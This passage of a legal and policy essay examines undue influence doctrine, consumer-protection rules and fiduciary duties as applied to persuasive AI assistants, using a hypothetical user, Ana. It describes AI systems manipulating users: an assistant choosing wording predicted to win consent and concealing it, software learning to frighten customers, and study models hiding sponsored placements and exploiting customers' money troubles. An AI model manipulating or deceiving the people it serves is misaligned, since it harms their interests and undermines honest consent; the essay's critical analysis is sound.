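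3. The court can then infer that the other party abused its influence, unless that party produces satisfactory evidence that it did not.
4. The other party tries to show that she decided freely, usually by proving that somebody independent advised her.
5. The judge weighs all the evidence and decides.

Lawyers call undue influence "actual" when the claimant has direct evidence of it and "presumed" when she relies on the inference, but the wrong is the same in both. Strictly, only the burden of producing evidence moves to the other party. The claimant must still win on the evidence as a whole, but the other party will usually lose if it offers no evidence. In an 1881 case, a father in financial trouble had persuaded his inexperienced children to mortgage their inheritance to pay his debts. Nobody could prove that he had pressured them, but he didn't come to court to explain himself, and the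 children won.

For some relationships, the law presumes that one party had influence over the other, and this presumption cannot be rebutted. These include parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, but not husband and wife. The claimant must still show that the transaction calls for explanation. Lord Nicholls thought the law would deserve ridicule if it presumed that every Christmas present or lawyer's reasonable fee resulted from undue influence.

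### Miss Allcard and the sisterhood

The requirement that a transaction call for explanation goes back to *Allcard v. Skinner*, an 1887 Court of Appeal decision. Miss Allcard, a wealthy merchant's daughter, had joined an Anglican sisterhood whose members gave up all their property. According to a newspaper report preserved in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, she gave the superior, Miss Skinner, stocks, shares and money worth about £8,000. She left in 1879 to become a Catholic, and some years later sued to recover what remained.

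The Spectator reported that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer. Lord Justice Lindley found no pressure on her beyond what came from her training, her vows and the sisterhood's rules, one of which forbade sisters to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. But she had given away almost everything she owned. He held that when friendship, charity or other ordinary motives can't reasonably account for a gift, "the burden is upon the donee to support the gift", which Miss Skinner couldn't do.

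Miss Allcard still lost because she waited about six years after leaving to sue. An agreement obtained by undue influence is voidable, meaning it stands until the victim challenges it. She can lose the right to challenge it by delaying or by affirming the agreement once she is free of the influence.

### Mrs Etridge and her solicitor's certificate

In 2001 the House of Lords heard eight appeals, seven of which concerned wives who had offered their homes as security for their husbands' debts. The banks wanted the homes, and the wives later said that their husbands had unduly influenced them. The banks' position resembled that of Ana's assistant when it didn't know that her cousin had frightened her.

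Lord Nicholls held that a bank is "put on inquiry" whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, and more generally whenever the guarantor and the debtor have a non-commercial relationship. The bank then has to take reasonable steps to make sure the wife understands the risk, but despite the phrase, it doesn't have to inquire into the marriage. In *Waller-Edwards*, the UK Supreme Court extended the rule to joint loans if more than a trivial part of the loan pays off one borrower's debts.

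Banks usually do this by obtaining written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her. The solicitor should meet her without her husband, explain in plain language that she could lose her home, and tell her that the decision is hers alone. The solicitor can advise her against signing, but should refuse to act only if someone is obviously doing her a grievous wrong.

Mrs Etridge signed a charge (a kind of mortgage) over a house without reading it, because she trusted her husband. A solicitor certified that he had explained the document to her, but he hadn't. She lost, because there was no evidence that her husband had abused her trust. The Lords added that the bank could have relied on the certificate anyway, since it didn't know the certificate was false. She also sued the solicitors for negligence and won £2, because the judge found that she would have signed even after a full explanation.

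A highly persuasive asker could easily collect certificates like this one. But one of Lord Nicholls's reasons for accepting them is weaker when the influence comes from software. He thought that questioning wives about their marriages would be intrusive, inconclusive and expensive, and that nobody could investigate what couples say to each other at home. Ana's conversations with her assistant took place on a company's computers, so with her permission the company could check what its system had said to her far more easily than a bank could investigate a marriage.

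### Advice that doesn't set anyone free

Lord Nicholls accepted that a person may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone else's influence. Proof that the person received advice is therefore only one piece of evidence. Courts consider whether the advice had an "emancipating effect", and several cases show why it might not.

In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* (1928), the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for British colonies, set aside a woman's gift to her nephew because the lawyer who advised her knew too little. She had signed the deed of gift in 1922, when the nephew managed all her affairs. Lord Hailsham, who gave the judgment, described her as wholly illiterate and of great age. The lawyer had acted in good faith and established that she understood the deed and was signing freely. But he hadn't discovered that it gave away almost everything she had,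 or told her that she could leave the nephew the property in her will instead. Lord Hailsham added that independent advice is the most obvious way to prove a free decision, but not the only one.

Sometimes the person never takes independent legal advice. In *Credit Lyonnais Bank Nederland NV v Burch*, an employee had worked for the same company since she was 18. She babysat for its director, Mr Pelosi, went on holiday with his family and trusted him completely. When the company ran short of money, he asked her to put up her flat as security and told her that the bank needed only another £20,000. She signed an unlimited guarantee. The bank had written to her twice, warning her that the guarantee was unlimited and recommending independent legal advice, but she took none. In 1996 the Court of Appeal set the mortgage aside.

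Even excellent independent advice can fail to make consent free. *Reconsidering Independent Advice* (2020) discusses Thorne v Kennedy, in which a woman signed two financial agreements at her fiancé's insistence. An independent solicitor had given her sound, detailed advice, including a warning not to sign. Australia's High Court set both agreements aside in 2017. She had understood how bad they were, but saw no real alternative if the wedding was to go ahead.

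Advice could fail to protect Ana in all these ways. An adviser who knew the fees but not the two predictions would be in the same position as the aunt's lawyer. If the assistant only recommended that Ana get advice, she might trust the assistant too much to seek it, as Miss Burch trusted Mr Pelosi. Even perfect advice might not remove a wish that the assistant had cultivated.

### Seven signs of over-persuasion

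American law offers a more concrete test. In 1964, police in California arrested a schoolteacher, Donald Odorizzi, for homosexual activity, which was then a crime. After he had gone 40 hours without sleep, his school's principal and the district superintendent came to his apartment. They said they wanted to help him and that he had no time to consult a lawyer. They told him the district would keep the arrest quiet if he resigned at once, but would otherwise fire him and publicize it. He resigned. After a court dismissed the criminal charges, the district refused to take him back.

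In Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District (1966), an appeals court held that the facts the plaintiff alleged might amount to undue influence if proved. The court described over-persuasion as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment" and listed seven signs of it. Persuasion may be excessive when several of these signs are present together, but one alone is not enough.

| Sign | Does it carry over to a chatbot? | Would a skilled system show it? |
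|---|---|---|
| Unusual or inappropriate time | Weakly, since people use chatbots at all hours | Only in its records, if it waited until she was tired |
| Unusual place | Hardly, since the phone is always with her | No |
| Demand to finish at once | Yes | No, if it can afford to wait |
| Extreme emphasis on the dangers of delay | Yes | No, if a mild reminder works as well |
| Several persuaders against one person | Partly, since one system can supply as many arguments as a team | No |
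| No outside adviser for the person | Yes, since most people talk to a chatbot alone | Perhaps, though it could suggest an adviser it expects to approve |
| Claims that there is no time to consult anyone | Yes | No |

The list would still catch crude systems, but most of its signs are signs of hurry, and Ana's assistant had a year. The experiments by Sabour and colleagues also suggest that a system with a hidden aim loses very little by avoiding suspicious tactics. The court's description of over-persuasion has the same weakness, because an assistant that sends 40 well-chosen true claims also convinces the judgment.

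The court's description of undue influence as a mismatch is more useful here. A mismatch can arise because one party is unusually weak, like a teacher who hasn't slept for 40 hours, or because the other is unusually strong. A rested, intelligent adult could be at a similar disadvantage if the capability gap were large enough.

### Can a chatbot hold the required kind of trust?

No court seems to have set aside an agreement because an AI system unduly influenced someone. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* describes a review of British law using four scenarios, including one about an AI companion that gradually makes a user's politics more intolerant. The review found significant gaps in every scenario.

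The trust requirement may be easier to meet than it looks. Lord Nicholls said that relationships vary infinitely and that the test is whether one party placed enough trust in the other. Ana could show that she had relied on her assistant for a year. Someone who started using a chatbot an hour ago might also meet the requirement, since the judge in *Thompson v Foy* noted that the necessary trust can arise during the disputed transaction.

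Undue influence cases often involve trusting someone to look after one's interests, which is different from trusting a calculator to be accurate. Companies now encourage people to trust AI systems to look after their interests. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, observes that companies routinely market these systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and that the systems cultivate trust and vulnerability in their users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that a companion's ability to adapt to a user's personality and tastes may also increase its influence over the user's behavior. A company that sells its assistant as a trusted adviser shouldn't be able to argue in court that nobody could reasonably have trusted it.

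### Influence without intentions

Paterson and Bant (2026) raise a more basic difficulty in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*. Courts generally apply the doctrine to influence between humans, while an AI system isn't sentient and pursues purposes that humans have defined but that it doesn't understand.

If a company built its assistant to win control of people's savings, the influence is plainly the company's, just as it would be if the company had sent a letter. The software described earlier, which learned to frighten customers without anyone intending it, is a harder case. Lord Nicholls said undue influence means someone has misused their influence, which suggests that somebody must have behaved improperly. But in a 2004 case, Pesticcio v Huet, Lord Justice Mummery said the court need not find a dishonest or wrongful act. In his view, when ordinary motives don't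 satisfactorily explain a transaction, public policy prevents influence that arises from trust from disadvantaging the victim.

Mummery's view would cover the frightened customers if they had trusted the software. Allcard v. Skinner supports that view, because nobody had schemed to take Miss Allcard's money and the influence came from the sisterhood's vows and rules. If an institution's rules can influence someone unduly without anyone intending it, so can a company's software. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Marks discusses, similarly propose treating AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and judging them by objective standards instead of looking for a state of mind.

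If the assistant had persuaded Ana to put her savings into another firm's fund, that firm would resemble the banks in Etridge. A court would have to extend the rule beyond loans and guarantees to put the firm on inquiry. That extension would be reasonable if the firm paid for such referrals, because it would then know that an adviser with a reason to persuade its customers had sent them.

Faraoni (2024), in *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, argues that existing doctrines in England and Italy don't cover manipulation that involves no deception. A system can find a person's private motive for signing and exploit it, but contract law treats motives as irrelevant. Faraoni proposes that courts consider the motive when an AI system manipulated someone, and make the resulting contract "para-void", a status between voidable and void (having no legal effect from the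 start). Faraoni's later article, *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (2026), considers whether such contracts are valid in the UK, where the EU's ban on manipulative AI doesn't apply.

Undue influence law already covers much influence that involves no deception, provided the person trusted the influencer. The gap Faraoni describes is therefore widest for systems that nobody particularly trusts, such as a shop's chatbot that infers a customer is lonely and sells her a subscription.

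### Ana's claim

Suppose Ana sues in England, and the company charges the usual 1 percent a year, or $2,000 on her $200,000, and lets her cancel whenever she likes. She can prove that she trusted the assistant, but many people pay someone to manage their savings on such terms, so the transaction probably doesn't call for explanation. The burden of proof would therefore stay with her. A company with a superhumanly persuasive AI system might never have to prove that consent was free if the system requests only ordinary-looking things.

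She could still win with the company's records. The assistant's predictions imply that 56 to 67 percent of the people like her who agreed to the first wording (50 to 60 of every 90) would have refused the second. She would therefore probably have refused the second wording too, and civil courts require her to show only that this is more likely than not. English law requires even less. Since a Court of Appeal decision in 2002, a claimant has only had to show that the undue influence was a factor in her decision, even if she might have agreed without it.

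She would also have to show that the influence was undue. The company would say that everyone who asks for something chooses their words, and Lord Nicholls warned judges not to condemn a husband for ordinary exaggeration about his business. But he also said that a husband whose wife relies on him for major financial decisions owes her candor and fairness. If an assistant owes its user the same duty, choosing a wording because of its 90% prediction and not telling Ana looks like a breach.

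Without the records, Ana would probably lose, which is a good reason to change the rule for systems like this one. If a system predicts a person's answers and uses the predictions to choose how it asks for something important, a court could treat that as calling for explanation, even if the terms are ordinary. The company would then have to show how its system had asked, which it can do much more easily than Ana can. Limiting the rule to important requests would address Lord Nicholls's worry about Christmas presents.

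If the company charged 3 percent and Ana couldn't cancel for ten years, she would pay about $60,000 in fees instead of $20,000, ignoring any growth in her savings. She wouldn't need a new rule, because existing law would require the company to justify the arrangement. A certificate saying that a lawyer had explained the fees shouldn't be enough. The company would have a stronger case if an adviser had seen the predictions and the planning notes, and had talked to Ana after she had spent some time away from the assistant.

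She would then have a reasonable time to act after the influence ended. Miss Allcard's time began when she left the sisterhood, but Ana's may have no start date if she still talks to her assistant every day.

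## Limiting sales pressure and holding expert advisers to the client's interest

Undue influence law would help Ana only if she went to court after signing. Legislators have also written rules that cover every sale of a certain kind, whether or not anyone sues. Some of these rules limit the pressure a seller may use, or give the customer time to recover from it. Others set standards for the quality of expert advice.

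### Time to change one's mind

A rule of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, lets people cancel purchases from door-to-door sellers until midnight of the third business day after the sale (FTC, 2019). The rule covers sales of at least $25 in the buyer's home and at least $130 at temporary locations, such as a hotel room or a fairground. It excludes securities and sales made entirely online, by mail or by telephone. Both exclusions apply to Ana's arrangement.

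The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive is more generous. It gives customers 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason, and it covers online and telephone sales as well as those on the doorstep. If the trader doesn't tell customers about this right, they get up to 12 more months. Member states may also extend the period to 30 days for sales made during unsolicited home visits.

Since June 2026, EU Directive 2023/2673 has required traders who make contracts through a website or app to provide a function there for withdrawing from them. ECC-Net, a network of European consumer centers, wants a similar function for ending subscriptions that takes no more than two or three clicks. The directive also gives people 14 days to withdraw from most financial services sold at a distance, and 30 days for personal pensions. This right excludes products such as shares and fund units, because customers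 could otherwise wait two weeks and cancel only if the price fell. If Ana lived in the EU, she might be able to cancel a contract for managing her savings, but not the investments made under it.

People seem to rarely use these rights after someone has talked them into a purchase. In a 2014 article, the American law professor Jeff Sovern reported on a survey of businesses subject to cooling-off rules, which found that their customers rarely canceled. Most of those customers may have been satisfied, but some had probably forgotten about the form or didn't want to admit a mistake. Online shoppers withdraw far more often. By some estimates, Germans send back about half of the clothes they order. But those shoppers can see when a jacket doesn't fit, and Ana has no similar way to tell that her assistant chose its wording to get her to agree.

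A cooling-off period also depends on the seller going away. A door-to-door salesman has left by the time his customer has second thoughts, but Ana's assistant would be there for all 14 days to answer each doubt as it came up. The delay would help her more if the assistant had to avoid the subject until the period ended.

### When selling becomes aggressive

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans aggressive selling. A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, and is likely to lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. The directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without force or threats, in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision.

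Undue influence under the directive requires pressure, so it is narrower than the English doctrine of the same name, under which quiet abuse of trust can be enough. In a 2019 case about Orange Polska, a Polish telephone company, couriers brought contracts to customers' doors and waited while they signed. The EU's Court of Justice held that this wasn't aggressive in itself, because undue influence involves "the forced conditioning of the consumer's will". A courier might exert undue influence by, for example, telling customers that they would get worse terms if they delayed.

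In 2024 the court decided a case closer to Ana's. An Italian bank, Compass Banca, had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance, and the Italian authorities objected that this framing could make people think they had to take both. The court accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions, but held that such an offer is not always aggressive, so the authorities must examine each case.

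Ana could argue that her assistant was in a position of power, since it knew her well enough to predict her answers. She would have more trouble showing that it had applied pressure, because it asked her politely and only once. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair. The aggressive ones include ignoring a request to leave someone's home, making persistent unwanted calls, and telling a customer that the seller will lose his job if she doesn't buy. Any of these would be hard for a customer to miss.

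### Stopping the conversation before it starts

Several countries have banned certain sales calls. Britain has prohibited most cold calls about pensions since January 2019. Since August 2026, France has required companies to get people's consent before making sales calls. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that an existing law on calls with artificial voices covers AI-generated voices. The law generally requires the recipient's prior consent.

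Unlike cooling-off rights, these bans don't depend on how well anyone resists persuasion, because callers who obey them don't make the call. But the British and French bans both make exceptions for some existing customers, on the reasonable assumption that people expect to hear from companies they already deal with. Ana's assistant already has a close relationship with her as a customer, and it can try to persuade her without calling, so these bans may not cover it.

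### The harm that Article 5 requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems outright. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, breaks the ban down into conditions that must all hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
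3. The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behavior.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the Act, the distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban targets influence people don't notice, and that it applies even when nobody intended to manipulate them. The ban could therefore cover the software described earlier, which learned to frighten customers without anyone planning it. That makes it better suited to restraining a skilled persuader than the older ban on aggressive selling.

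Penalties can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. *Chapter II*, a page in an independent guide to the Act, says that no consent can make a prohibited practice lawful. A company therefore couldn't defend a manipulative system by showing that its users had consented to it.

The requirement of harm rules out many cases, though. The Act's preamble mentions serious effects on health or on financial interests. Ana would surely suffer significant harm if the assistant manipulated her into a speculative investment and she lost $150,000, but probably not if it manipulated her into paying an ordinary fee of $2,000 a year for competent management. Someone can wrong a person without harming her in this sense, as when a trespasser sneaks into her garden and waters the plants. Article 5 therefore protects people's welfare more than their control over their own affairs.

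Harm that builds up slowly is a further difficulty. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers significant harms that accumulate over time, but doubts that it will prevent those from months or years of seemingly insignificant conversations with a chatbot. Krook is mainly concerned with therapy chatbots, but the worry applies equally to a year of small remarks about money, none of which would look like a manipulative technique on its own.

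Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5, effective 2 December. The amendment postponed other parts of the Act but left the ban on manipulation in force.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the 2005 directive and carry over its ban on aggressive practices. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text before it becomes law. As proposed, the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

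One new provision would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would cover every trader with an online interface, whereas the similar current rule covers only online platforms. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for certain widespread violations. The provision doesn't require significant harm, so it might fill part of the gap that Article 5 leaves. It is less clear whether choosing between two sentences in a chat counts as designing or operating an interface.

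The proposal would also ban specific designs. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts 62 practices on its blacklist, including ten manipulative designs known as dark patterns, such as creating a false impression of scarcity and presenting refusal as the wrong choice. Such a list makes enforcement easier, but the experiments by Sabour and colleagues suggest that a persuasive system could avoid everything on it and lose little of its influence.

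Experts disagree about how well the proposal would protect people who are vulnerable only at certain moments. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the proposal's recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. But those circumstances would have to be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, stresses that exhaustion or loneliness can change how someone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect such states and adapt to them. This criticism seems right about Ana, since being tired on a Tuesday evening is hardly grave, but an assistant that knows she is tired can exploit it.

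More broadly, Domínguez de Olazábal complains that the proposal still leaves people to protect themselves. Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch for addictive features, which include certain AI interactions. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models.

The most novel articles concern AI agents that make contracts for consumers. Under Article 26, a consumer would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer chose. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by two lawyers at the firm William Fry, describes this requirement as a duty of loyalty turned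 into a product specification.

The lawyers expect the rule to favor agents funded by subscriptions, since agents that earn commissions would have to ask for consent repeatedly. But an agent that is good at getting consent would lose little by asking. Article 26 also excludes financial services, so it wouldn't apply to Ana's savings.

### One fund, three standards

Financial regulation has long dealt with experts who profit from their clients' decisions. American law has three standards for investment recommendations, each more demanding than the last.

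The least demanding standard is suitability, set out in Rule 2111 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers. A broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits at least some investors and that it suits this customer, given her age, finances, goals, experience and tolerance for risk. A series of trades must also not be excessive together, even if each is suitable on its own.

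Since June 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has applied Regulation Best Interest, in place of Rule 2111, to brokers' recommendations to retail customers. A broker must act in the customer's best interest when making a recommendation and may not put its own interest first. It must consider costs and reasonably available alternatives, disclose conflicts of interest, and limit some of them. It may not run time-limited sales contests for particular securities.

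Investment advisers, unlike brokers, owe their clients a fiduciary duty, the kind that lawyers owe clients and trustees owe beneficiaries. It includes a duty of care and a duty of loyalty, which forbids advisers to put their own interests above the client's. It usually lasts throughout the relationship, unlike a broker's duty.

Suppose Ana's AI assistant recommends that she put her $200,000 into a fund that charges 1.2 percent a year, or $2,400. The company that runs the assistant receives $1,000 of that fee. The fund suits her age and goals, but an otherwise identical fund charges 0.2 percent, or $400. Ana accepts the assistant's recommendation and is delighted with it.

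| Standard | What the adviser must show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | The fund fits Ana's circumstances | Probably passes |
| Regulation Best Interest | The fund is in her interest, given its cost and the alternatives | Almost certainly fails |
| Fiduciary duty | The same, with the adviser's loyalty continuing after the sale | Fails |

The two higher standards differ in how long the duty lasts. Suppose the cheapest such fund had charged 0.5 percent when the assistant recommended it, and an identical one charging 0.2 percent appeared two years later. A broker would have met its duty on the day of the recommendation, but an adviser managing Ana's money would normally have to notice the new fund, which would save her $600 a year.

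### Looking past the client's yes

Ana's enthusiasm did not affect the result of any of the three tests. This is deliberate, because every client who complains about bad advice accepted it. If acceptance were a defense, the duty would protect only clients who refused the advice and so didn't need protection.

These duties suit cases with a large capability gap because the more a client relies on an expert's judgment, the less her agreement shows about the quality of the advice. An examiner can compare a fund with her circumstances and the alternatives without reconstructing what anyone said to her, and the fund's fees are the same however persuasive the adviser was. If an assistant has advised 10,000 people on the same choice, the examiner can also check whether it keeps recommending the expensive fund.

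An adviser can still get around the standards by changing the client's goals and tolerance for risk. Suitability depends partly on these, and the adviser usually learns them from the client. An assistant that had spent a year encouraging Ana to be more adventurous could then recommend a risky fund that matched her new answers. Examiners would need to see how her answers had changed and what the assistant had said in the meantime.

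The fiduciary standard also relies partly on consent. In the SEC's interpretation, an adviser may keep a conflict of interest if it fully discloses the conflict and the client gives informed consent. The adviser can't rely on that consent if the circumstances show that the client didn't understand the conflict, and even with valid consent, the advice must be in the client's interest. But a client might fully understand a conflict and still accept it because the adviser was so persuasive.

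### Does it help to disclose a conflict?

Telling clients about an adviser's conflicts of interest has a mixed record. In experiments that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better look at it. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When the researchers disclosed this incentive, the advisers exaggerated more. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and did worse than guessers who weren't told about the incentive.

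Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that disclosing a conflict of interest can make people more likely to follow advice they distrust. Once an adviser has admitted a conflict, turning down the advice can look like an accusation of bias. The effect was weaker when somebody else disclosed the conflict, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. The case for cooling-off periods is therefore stronger than the low cancellation rates suggest.

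Disclosure can also work by changing what advisers do. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, more of them avoided it if they had to disclose it. A company might likewise give up commissions rather than have its assistant mention them in every conversation.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI. People may worry less about offending software, though someone attached to an AI companion might worry just as much. A persuasive assistant could also choose the disclosure least likely to discourage its listener. Krook reports growing evidence that labeling a system as AI increases users' trust in it, though such a label is different from admitting a conflict of interest.

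Existing AI models don't reliably disclose conflicts of interest. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton University in which, most of the time, models recommended sponsored products over identical alternatives, even when the sponsored ones cost twice as much, and failed to disclose paid placements. The paper also cites Walmart's chief executive, who said that shoppers who used the company's AI assistant spent about 35 percent more than those who didn't. That figure is weaker evidence that AI assistants steer shoppers, because people planning a large purchase may be more likely to use one.

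### Proposals to make AI companies fiduciaries

In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose that both the developers and the deployers of AI agents should owe users a duty of loyalty. They argue that disclosure works only for consumers who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and good alternatives if they dislike what they learn. The duty would fall on companies because software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages.

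The framework has four obligations. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent. They could not steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests. They could use data from an agent's interactions only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. In areas such as financial services, the agent would need the user's affirmative consent before taking certain high-stakes actions.

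The restriction on data might protect Ana best. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare it to a lawyer's duty not to trade stocks on a client's information, which the lawyer breaches even if the client suffers no harm. Ana's assistant used a year of conversations to predict her answers, which she never instructed it to do. Under this restriction, the company would be at fault before the assistant mentioned her savings. Requiring affirmative consent would protect her much less, since she gave that consent when she said yes.

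Their proposal has another gap in a case like Ana's. The duty of loyalty would apply only when an agent acts within the authority delegated to it, and Ana's assistant was still asking for authority over her savings. Unless its earlier tasks had already made the company her fiduciary, the duty might not begin until after the conversation in which she most needed it.

Marks avoids this problem by tying the duty to trust. A court would consider how a company marketed and designed its system, how the system presented itself to users, and how they actually relied on it. On this view, an AI system's own speech can create the duty, although the company that deployed it would be responsible. The duty of loyalty would bar kickbacks, self-dealing, and the exploitation of emotional reliance, which could include a manipulative request for new authority. Companies couldn't avoid the duty by disclaiming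 it in their terms of service.

The two proposals also differ on who has to act. Marks thinks courts can start now, because they have always recognized new fiduciary relationships case by case. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to impose the duty without legislation, because the common law of agency requires the user to directly control the agent's actions, and users don't have that control over a developer. Marks relies on a more flexible test, but no client can count on winning until a court has adopted it.

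Ayres and Balkin want the law to judge AI systems by objective standards instead of intentions, and they would apply fiduciary standards where AI performs a fiduciary's function. Marks objects that this assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is when an AI system does so.

Senator Mark Warner released a draft AI AGENT Act in June 2026. It would have providers of AI agents register with the FTC and would prohibit agents from benefiting themselves to the user's detriment. As of August, it remained a discussion draft.

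### Shareholders and other objections

Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known objection in 2019, in reply to an earlier proposal by Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain to make digital platforms "information fiduciaries". They argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and can't also be loyal to its users if the company profits by getting those users to spend more time and money.

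Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that health care and finance already manage this conflict, where duties to patients and clients coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. Marks proposes a narrower duty that comes from a particular deployment, so the corporation doesn't owe it to all its users. Shareholders are entitled only to profits the company can earn lawfully, so a clear legal duty to users would settle many conflicts. It would be harder to keep a company from training its assistant to persuade users in profitable ways that are difficult to classify as disloyal.

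Companies may also object that nobody knows how to specify loyalty for systems they don't fully understand. Owens and Law reply that if a company can't ensure its agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to deploy them, not a reason to leave them unregulated. This is persuasive for an agent that manages people's savings, but less so for one that suggests recipes, where an occasional disloyal recommendation does little harm.

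Enforcement is a more practical worry. Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that users would rarely see a breach and that most would lose too little to sue. They therefore recommend that companies report harmful incidents to the FTC, and that agents carry verifiable credentials showing who controls them and what the user has authorized. Neither measure would reveal that an agent had obtained consent by manipulation, because the records would show an ordinary authorization.

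Loyalty also can't answer Kumar's original question, since his babysitter was loyal to the child and still chose the child's answer.

### Rules that wait for someone to notice

A skilled persuader weakens some of these rules much more than others, depending on what the client has to do for the rule to help her.

| Rule | What the client must do | Effect of a more skilled persuader |
|---|---|---|
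| Cooling-off and withdrawal rights | Have doubts in time and cancel | Much weaker |
| Ban on aggressive practices | Usually notice the pressure and complain | Much weaker |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Understand the conflict and discount the advice enough | Much weaker |
| Cold-calling bans | Report a call she can easily recognize | Little change |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Nothing, if a regulator finds the manipulation and the harm | Weaker, because manipulation is harder to find |
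| Suitability, best interest and fiduciary duties | Nothing, if an examiner reviews the advice | Little change, unless the persuader has altered her goals |

In the experiments by Sabour and colleagues, only 13 percent of participants with a financial problem mentioned signs that the simpler manipulative assistant had an ulterior motive. Suppose an assistant talks 100 people into an overpriced fund, and only the 13 who are suspicious consider canceling. Even if all 13 cancel, 87 people keep the fund. An examiner who compared the fund's fees with those of an identical fund would object to all 100 sales.

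Duties about the quality of advice protect clients from bad outcomes, and most clients care more about those outcomes than about how an adviser phrased a question. But if the assistant had manipulated the same 100 people into the cheaper fund, the examiner would have nothing to object to. If Ana's fund was cheap and right for her, nobody checking the advice would have a reason to ask how the assistant got her to buy it.

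## Building an agent that gains nothing from a yes

By the time an examiner looks at Ana's fund, she has already given her assistant consent. Designers of such a system could intervene earlier by changing what it gains when she agrees. Many AI systems are goal-directed, meaning they choose the action they predict will score best on some measure of success. If designers give such a system the rule "act only with consent", they also give it a reason to obtain consent.

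### Nine points for one wording, four for the other

Suppose the assistant scores 10 points if it manages Ana's savings and 0 if it doesn't. Without the rule, it could simply move the money, and her opinion wouldn't affect its score. Under the rule, the assistant's message affects Ana's state of mind, which affects her answer. Her answer determines whether the assistant may manage the money and so earn the points.

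The first wording has a 90% chance of getting a yes, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points on average. The second is worth 4. An assistant that maximizes its score will use the first, even if nobody told it to be persuasive, and it would give up to 5 points to find that wording.

An agent has a control incentive over something if it has a reason to influence that thing because its own success depends on it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a graphical test for this. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, an agent can have a control incentive over something only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to the agent's payoff. Ana's state of mind and her answer both lie on such a path.

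The rule is still far better than no rule, because Ana can refuse. But it moves the pressure from her bank account to her mind, and banning the first wording might only move the pressure again. If the assistant could lose 1 point by spending a year on small remarks that raise her chance of agreeing to the second wording from 40% to 95%, that plan would be worth 8.5 points. The assistant had no reason to choose it while the first wording was available and worth 9 points, but after the ban it is the best option.

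### Do existing systems learn to win people over?

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave when a company wants a particular answer from a customer. They gave 15 models everyday choices between two options, such as a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher from an airline. They recorded which option each model recommended on its own, then told it to get customers to take the other one.

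The nine open models in the study pushed that other option in 13.9 percent of replies before the instruction and 54.1 percent after it. The figure rose to 69.3 percent when the instruction promised 100 points for success and told the model to think about what the customer believed, wanted and feared, though the study can't separate the effect of the points from that of the advice. Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles to support the pitch. One told a customer who was short of money that this was a reason to take the smaller voucher.

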